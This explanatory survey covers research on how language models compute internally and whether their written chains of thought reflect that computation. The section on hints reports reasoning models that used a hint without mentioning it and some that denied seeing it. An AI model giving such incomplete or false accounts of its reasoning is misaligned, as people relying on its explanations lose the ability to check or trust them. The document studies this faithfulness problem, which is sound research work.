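Large language models are harder to study, partly because a single neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP layer, often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers can often label a feature from the texts that activate it. They can then trace which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt.

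One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The copy also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

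The copy is only an approximation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features active, and the model produced words that weren't capitals. In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the state to find the capital.

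This shows that a model trained on real text can compute an intermediate result and use it, but not how often that happens. Lindsey and colleagues found their method informative on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Their copy of the model also reuses the original's attention patterns, so it can't be used to explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on.

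Researchers at Anthropic tested more questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for words that a model is in a position to say, even if it never does. It uses the average effect of a small change in the activations:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

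$h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those in the last layer at the same or a later position. The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ estimates what they would contribute to the last layer, and the model's usual final step converts that estimate into a ranking of tokens.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this changed the answer to match the new intermediate word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

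The model probably used the animal before it had the number, because swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the direction for "spider" already contained part of the answer "8", swapping it would also swap the answers, and both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

The team also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text is positive or negative hardly changed. Scores on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

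The lens misses a lot, though. In a broader test with countries, animals, months and number words, swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Number words did worst, either because the model calculates with small numbers in some other way or because the lens doesn't find the right directions for them. The lens also works only for concepts whose names are single tokens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the directions to thoughts people can consciously report, but the evidence about two-step questions doesn't depend on that comparison. Outsiders can't repeat the interventions on Anthropic's models, though *J-Space*, an independent explainer, applies the lens to a small example on an open model.

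### When does two-step inference appear?

Models can have trouble combining facts like this without writing anything down. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a "curse of two-hop reasoning", in which standard transformers fail to combine facts they learned separately. It notes that they usually retrieve single facts in their early layers. By the time a model has found that Dallas is in Texas, it may have passed the layers that store the capital of Texas. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites research suggesting that a model often has to learn each fact twice, presumably so it can also use the fact at a later step. Writing the intermediate answer avoids the problem, because the model then starts again from its first layer with "Texas" in the text.

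*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied two-step inference in transformers trained on artificial facts. The models learned to combine facts in new ways only after training continued long past the point where they fitted their training examples, a delayed improvement known as grokking. This suggests that a test early in training can underestimate what a network will eventually learn.

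However, a sudden rise in scores doesn't necessarily mean the network has switched from memory to a new method. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* studied a type of transformer that reuses its layers, which lets it look up facts again at a later step. On questions like those in training, the network followed the same internal path before and after grokking. After grokking, it could also use facts in that path that it had previously only memorised. The study also found that grokking and the formation of the general circuit can each happen without the other.

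These results come from toy experiments, and it is hard to say what they imply for web-scale training. The experiments repeat a small set of facts many times, whereas developers repeat most web documents only a few times, if at all. But a common fact, such as Austin being the capital of Texas, appears in many different documents.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic lets us compare structure and patchwork more closely, because we know exactly what a general method looks like. To add 36 and 59 on paper, most people add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

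Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method when it adds 36 and 59 and answers immediately. One group of features estimates the total, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". Another group uses only the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The method has no separate step for carrying, although the explanation the model generated when prompted included one. The next section discusses this mismatch.

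The last-digit feature also works outside plain sums. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had evidently not stored this addition separately for each kind of text.

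*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes less orderly computations in four open models: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-J. All were trained on real corpora, and the team didn't fine-tune them on arithmetic. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which reads each number up to 1,000 as one token.

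To find the parts of the network that matter, the researchers ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one part's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model's output then moved towards the second answer, they counted that part as important. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by its score for the correct answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

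The researchers then plotted when each important neuron was active, and could classify 91% of these neurons by simple rules. For subtraction, one neuron responded to results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even. Each neuron contributed a little to the scores, and the model gave the answer with the highest total.

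A made-up example with three such rules shows how this could work for 36 + 59. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Possible answer | Sum is in the 90s | Sum ends in 5 | Sum is odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 96 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single rule produces 95. The real model has thousands of these neurons, and some don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, so the correct answer doesn't always rank first.

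The neurons cause the answers. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually had less effect on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues also chose neurons for individual problems based on the rules each problem fit. Removing these lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. When the model answered incorrectly, the relevant neurons were present but together gave the right number slightly less support than when it answered correctly.

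Pythia had used this method since at least the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. The neurons' rules developed gradually, without a sudden change like the one in the grokking experiments. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

The researchers had to define the rules before counting the neurons that fit them, and people tend to look for patterns they can name. Different rules might describe the same neurons equally well. The researchers also warn that models could work differently if they split numbers into single digits, since the method people learn at school depends on separating the digits.

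### Orbits without gravity

A model that relies on a collection of shortcuts can be very accurate on the task it was trained on, and its reliance on them may show only when it is given a related task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately from their shape, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces behind them and could be applied to other problems.

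Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits well even in systems it hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned something like Newton's laws should have done this easily, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit the predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they used.

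They also devised a more general test. In their version for games, each state of the game gets a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune a model on a few labelled games and ask it to label others, then repeat this with many sets of labels. A model that has learned to think of games in terms of their states should give the same label to two games that lead to the same state, and should often give different labels to games that lead to different ones. If $\hat m(x)$ is the label for a game $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is its state, the two measures are

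$$P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Both are necessary, because a model that labels every game 0 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

On Othello, the labels depended more on which moves were legal next than on the board itself. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, in which Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues showed that a network uses the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested something different, and showed that networks trained on the game don't necessarily rely on the board when they learn something new. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so distinguishing them does little to improve a network's immediate next-token predictions. Networks can still learn to distinguish them, as the experiments on belief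 states showed.

The orbit result is also limited evidence against language models. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a fixed path around its sun. A network could predict such paths from their geometry, as Kepler did, and computing forces wouldn't improve its predictions. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying laws, but weak evidence about what a language model learns about physics. This network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a web corpus contains many statements of Newton's laws and worked examples that use them.

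### Do the accounts conflict?

The evidence doesn't divide neatly into orderly toy models and messy real ones:

| Training data | Evidence of structure | Evidence of patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data (toy models) | The Othello board; planning in word problems; two-step inference after long training | Late-game shortcuts in Othello; orbits without forces |
| Real corpora | Dallas, Texas and Austin; swaps such as spider for ant | Arithmetic neurons; the direct path from Dallas to Austin |

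The two accounts of addition largely agree about what the models compute. Nikankin and colleagues' neurons for a range of results have much the same function as Lindsey and colleagues' features for a rough total, and both teams found components that respond to properties such as the last digit. The accounts differ mainly over how the computation is organised. Lindsey and colleagues trace an ordered path from the inputs through a table of last digits to the sum, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules whose effects add up. The teams studied different models with different methods, and the methods may account for some of this disagreement.

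Whether to call the result an algorithm depends partly on the range of numbers involved. A rough total that is off by less than 5, together with the correct last digit, always gives the right sum, so this method works for two-digit numbers. But it doesn't extend to ten-digit numbers, because it leaves the middle digits undetermined. Dziri and colleagues' multiplication tests showed errors of this kind. Rules of uneven strength might also help explain why GPT-J multiplied common numbers much better than rare ones, though nobody has tested that connection directly.

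A model can also combine structured and patchwork processes in one answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and separate interventions confirmed the order. The model therefore carried out the operations in the right sequence, with each result available for the next step. It may well have obtained each result by adding up the effects of many simple rules, in which case it used a patchwork of rules within a structured sequence of steps.

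Most of this evidence comes from problems the models answered correctly in a single pass. Nikankin and colleagues used only correctly solved problems to find their circuit, and the Jacobian lens experiments began by checking that the intermediate word was present. These methods have so far shown much less about longer problems, where a model usually writes out its working.

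## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

Most proofs and worked solutions in a corpus leave out how anyone found them. A model trained on this text learns what a good argument looks like, and can write one even if it reached its answer some other way.

### Valid, useful and faithful steps

A chain of thought is valid if each step follows from what came before. It is useful if writing it makes a correct answer more likely, and faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. A chain can have any of these properties without the others.

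In the 36 + 59 example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 95 by combining a rough total with the last digit, but its explanation described carrying the 1. That explanation is valid but not faithful, and it can't have been useful because the answer came first. Another model might write "30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 16, 80 + 15 = 95". These steps aren't valid, but writing down the 80 may still have been useful. A third model might write "6 + 9 = 14, write 4, carry 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and answer 94 because of those steps. Its steps are faithful but neither valid nor useful.

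A reader can check validity from the text alone, and an experimenter can measure usefulness by comparing accuracy with and without the steps. Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody has a complete record of the model's internal process to compare them with. Researchers therefore change the steps or the question and see what happens to the answer.

### Deleting steps and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote an average of four sentences of reasoning before answering. When the researchers deleted all of this reasoning, the model gave the same answer more than 90% of the time on three tests of school science, but less than 40% of the time on AQuA, a test of algebra word problems.

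In one experiment, researchers had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence of a model's written reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct option was slightly closer to 6%, but the model had clearly followed the altered text in its calculation.

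A model's answers can depend on its written steps even when writing them hardly improves accuracy. On LogiQA, writing steps raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet AQuA was the only test where the answers depended more on the steps.

Where written steps did help, Lanham and colleagues found that the content of the steps mattered. Replacing the steps with rows of dots, which gives the model just as many tokens to compute with, didn't raise accuracy. Paraphrasing the steps barely changed accuracy, so the choice of words didn't encode hidden information that the model relied on. However, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 New York University study in which dots did work in place of readable steps. Lanham and colleagues' model may never have learned to use dots this way.

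Larger models depended less on their written steps. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models also depended less on the steps when addition problems were easier, since a model needs the steps less when it can already answer the question.

Neither result of these tests is conclusive. If the answer stays the same after steps are deleted, the model may have done the same calculation internally, so the deleted steps could still have been accurate. If the answer changes, the text affected it but may still leave out other causes. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) addresses the first problem by changing the model instead of the text. After a model was trained to unlearn the content of certain steps, its written steps supported a different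 answer, which suggests that it had been using that content internally. People often didn't find the most influential steps plausible as explanations.

Newer models write much longer chains, and many of the steps seem to have little effect on the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, a 2025 study of open reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of steps had minimal effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that steps stop influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through a chain. But a real check of a correct result would also leave the answer unchanged. Some steps may also matter only because they lead to others. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) therefore remove each part of a chain in turn and measure how much less probable every later part becomes, instead of looking only at the answer.

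### Hints that the steps leave out

Another test adds something to the question that is likely to affect the answer but isn't a good reason for it. Suppose a model answers B, then answers C when a note suggesting C is added to the prompt. If its written steps give reasons for C without mentioning the note, they leave out a cause of the answer.

According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used prompts whose solved examples favoured a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its steps gave other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, these models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

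When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, that is strong evidence that its written steps are incomplete. It is weaker evidence that the steps don't affect the answer, because the hint could influence which steps the model writes, and those steps could then produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly separates faithfulness about hints from faithfulness in ordinary reasoning, and stresses that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the chain.

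*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a comparison of 12 open models in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers can lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Such training doesn't directly reward a model for describing its process accurately.

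### Training on steps from the wrong problem

If steps help because they teach a method, then training on steps from unrelated problems should ruin the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used a search algorithm called A*, which keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

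$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

$g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is the distance from cell $n$ to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm prints each cell that it adds to the list or finishes exploring, so a program can check every line of a trace.

The team trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct path alone, and others from a search trace followed by the path. For a third group, the team shuffled the traces, so each maze had its own correct path but another maze's search trace. They trained separate models on tree-like mazes, which have no loops, and on cave-like mazes, which can have them.

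| Training text | Tree-like mazes solved (%) | Valid traces among solved (%) | Cave-like mazes solved (%) | Valid traces among solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9 | 97.7 | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Another maze's trace, correct path | 83.3 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 |

The path-only training resembles training on a corpus of finished solutions. Adding a record of the search raised accuracy by 70 points, but a record of the wrong search helped just as much. The steps can therefore improve accuracy without being valid, and the gain doesn't prove that the model learned to search. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces solved 89.1% of cave-like mazes, up from 56.2%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

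Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled share grew. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that intermediate text is like mumbling to jog one's memory. The irrelevant traces may instead have helped only during training, by teaching the model how grids and coordinates work, and not when it solved a new maze. One could separate these explanations by making the trained model answer without writing a trace.

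The validity figures also come from a strict test. One wrong operation makes a trace invalid, even if the trace is thousands of tokens long and the rest of it guided the model to the path. On familiar tree-like mazes, nearly all the normally trained model's correct answers still came with perfect traces. The experiment shows that steps can help without describing a solution, but not that they usually help this way.

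### The "mirage" study

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* tests what happens when a model has to combine steps in a way it wasn't trained on. Its main experiments use two operations on short strings of letters. One is the shift cipher again, with a shift of 13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. In each problem, the model has to apply two operations in a row, and the chain of thought shows the string after the first.

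Models trained from scratch made no errors on combinations of operations from their training data. Those trained on three of the four possible combinations got the whole chain right on the fourth only 0.01% of the time. A model asked to apply the cipher twice, which should turn APPLE back into APPLE, wrote NCCYR correctly after the first step but then tended to move the first letter to the end, as it had in training.

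A model trained on only one order of the two operations and tested on the other got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. It had repeated the steps from training instead of the requested ones, and the answers were still right because the two operations give the same result in either order. Fine-tuning on a very small share of the new combinations (about 0.015% of the data) was enough to fix the failures on combinations. Models also failed when strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training.

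The study concludes that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. Its experiments support this for the models it trained, but with only two operations and three combinations to learn, a model has little reason to learn the operations as separate, reusable parts. The study's theorem doesn't settle the general question either. It bounds the expected loss on test problems:

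$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale of 0 to 1. If the test contains only problems that could never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$. The loss can't exceed $B$, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model doing perfectly on new combinations.

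In his blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke objects that the study's model had only about 600,000 parameters. The study's current version partly addresses this by reporting similar results from models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and from fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion. His other objections still apply. The toy problems involve no ordinary language and no choice between approaches, so a model never needs to abandon one approach for another. The study also doesn't compare models with people, who rely on familiar templates too.

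Other work finds that writing out steps can help a model solve problems beyond those it was trained on. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that the error on an unseen chain is at most the sum of the errors on its steps times a factor that doesn't grow with the number of steps. The result requires training that covers every kind of step, and text that contains all the information needed for the next step. In their experiments, models trained on short chains could solve longer ones, and writing down the current state of the problem was crucial. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also reports that a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps succeeded on longer ones.

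### Right answers from wrong derivations

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) tested how much it matters whether a model writes out the intermediate equations. They fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy learned to write only the operations: subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. Another also wrote the new equation after each operation, so "divide both sides by −4" was followed by "2x + 13 = 33". A third gave the answer directly.

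| What the model writes before its answer | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4 |
| Operations only | 58.7 |
| Operations and every new equation | 97.3 |

Writing only the operations was hardly better than writing nothing. Writing the equations helped, and not just because it made the training examples longer, since the result was nearly the same when the researchers gave that model fewer examples to equalise the number of training tokens.

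Nadgir and colleagues also measured derivation accuracy, the share of problems on which the steps are correct. When the model that wrote only operations answered correctly, its steps were wrong 16.6% of the time. It therefore got both the steps and the answer right on about 49% of problems, compared with 58.7% for the answer alone. The model that wrote every equation never reached a correct answer through incorrect steps unless the researchers interfered.

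Inserting random operations such as "add 5 to both sides" forced the model that wrote equations to undo each one, and it often failed. With a 20% chance of an insertion at each step, it got 333 problems right, and only 26% of those included an inserted operation. The model that wrote only operations got 473 right, 65% of them with an insertion. It was more robust largely because its answers didn't depend much on what it had written. The first model relied more on its written steps, so they reflected more faithfully how it reached its answers, but errors in them did more damage.

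Nadgir and colleagues call it pattern recognition when a model's answers depend less on its written steps. That goes beyond the evidence, because a model could also do some of the algebra internally without writing it down. The results also differ from those on mazes, where irrelevant text helped, so whether extra text is enough evidently depends on the task. In a second task, answering questions about who believes what in a story, a model that restated the events and the changes they caused got 43.8% right, while one that restated the events and the resulting beliefs got 86.6%.

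The researchers also tested two larger Qwen models without fine-tuning them. When the 14-billion-parameter model could see only the question and the last 70 tokens of its own text, it kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, though its correct solutions were normally about 1,000 tokens long. When it saw 70 tokens chosen at random from its earlier text instead, it solved none of the problems. The recent text contained information that the model needed for the next step.

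A model can therefore depend on its written steps to reach an answer even though they don't fully show how it got there. It may need "2x + 13 = 33" on the page to continue, but the page doesn't show how the network divided −132 by −4, or why it divided at that point. The network may have obtained 33 from a collection of simple rules like those the previous section described for addition. These omissions matter much more for understanding why a model recommended a medical treatment than for checking a proof. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, but a hint in the patient's notes could change the recommendation without appearing in the explanation.

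Outsiders usually can't inspect the original steps of the leading commercial models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a summary of the model's chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

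## Does later training create reasoning or draw on what pre-training left?

Models began to write very long chains of thought once developers trained them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training may have taught them to reason, or it may have made them more often use methods they had already learned in pre-training. If the second account is right, a base model's test scores understate how much it learned from text.

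### Learning from right and wrong answers

In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a popular algorithm that the DeepSeekMath team introduced, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

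Training makes a solution more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The checker ignores the steps, so a bad derivation that happens to reach the right answer gets the same value as a proof.

If all eight solutions are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because no solution is better than the others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems at the limit of the model's ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would produce a correct solution in only about one of every 125 groups of eight. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, although what the model learns from one problem may help it with another.

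### Pass@k

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers give it many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60%. If we compare single attempts, the model looks as if it has gained a new ability. But given 64 attempts, the base model would already succeed at least once about 96% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁴ is about 0.04. Training raises that to practically 100%, which looks more like making an existing ability more reliable.

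Training can even raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while lowering its pass@64, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts. A base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. If the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never, its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, while its pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

In practice, researchers collect n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from them include a correct one:

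$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct attempts out of ten, for example, pass@3 is 53%.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with copies trained by reinforcement learning. The trained copies did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained copy solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had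 not solved.

The effect of longer training is clearest in a run that Yue and colleagues did themselves. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on one part of Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on another part.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
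| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain on single attempts comes early in training, and most of the loss at 256 attempts comes later. The loss isn't inevitable, since at 256 attempts three of the six algorithms the team compared slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six beat it on MATH500. These differences amount to a few problems, but they don't fit the team's statement that base models consistently win when given many attempts.

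When k is large, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems the model could sometimes answer without working them out, and read the model's solutions to the hardest ones that remained. Of six such AIME problems they could judge, the base model had a correct chain of thought for five. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it had one for 24 of 25.

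Their standard may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct, for a problem about 900 residents who own up to four kinds of thing, reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. It uses 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and 805 where the sum is 905. The method is valid, so the answer isn't a random guess, but a checker that read the steps would have rejected the solution.

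Distillation, training one model on text written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored well above its base model at every k. Through next-token prediction, the smaller model can learn successful methods from the traces that it might never find by itself, whereas reinforcement learning trains it only on its own attempts. However, the team's runs were short, and it left open whether much more training would change the outcome.

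### Choosing among the formats in the corpus

Yue and colleagues didn't know what text their base models had learned from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on open data. (This is a different team from the one that removed code from its corpus.) The corpus contained mathematical documents, code and up to three collections of solved problems, each with its own recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions are short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1's use code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2's are in ordinary language. After pre-training, a model answered in a mixture of the formats it had seen.

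Reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions then led a model with 150 million parameters to write almost everything in the TinyGSM format within one pass through the questions. Its accuracy rose the most during this switch, and its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. So a large part of the improvement came from the model settling on one way of answering that it had already learned from the corpus.

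The model didn't always settle on the best format or the most common one. At the start of one run, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet it moved to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the starting mixture was similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model moved to OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up with lower accuracy. A model with a billion parameters, trained on all three collections, chose ordinary language, its least common format at the start.

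Later training does more than select a format, because a model that had seen only TinyGSM also improved. Practice on GSM8K's easy questions also raised the billion-parameter models' scores on the harder MATH-500, from 33.4% to 43.6% for a model pre-trained with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 and from 4.8% to 9.6% for one pre-trained with TinyGSM alone. The models that gained most had already trained on problems resembling those in MATH. On recent AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues found little or no gain on single attempts.

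### Habits of checking and backtracking

A corpus can also teach ways of searching for an answer. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied these with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters with the same reinforcement learning. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen 2.5 reached about 60% and Llama 3.2 only 30%.

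The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen came to check and backtrack more often, while Llama hardly did either.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones if they displayed the habits. When placeholder tokens of the same length replaced the reasoning, Llama reached only 30% to 35% accuracy, so longer answers alone didn't help.

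The team also tried to teach Llama the habits through more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions with thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. A control set of the same size and format, made from pages with little sign of the habits, gave only a limited improvement.

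This is good evidence that training text can determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, at least on a game that rewards trying combinations and checking them. It is weaker evidence that the habits must come from the bulk of pre-training, because very little text, compared with Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, was enough to add them. Qwen's developers haven't disclosed its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its habits came from ordinary web pages or from synthetic solutions.

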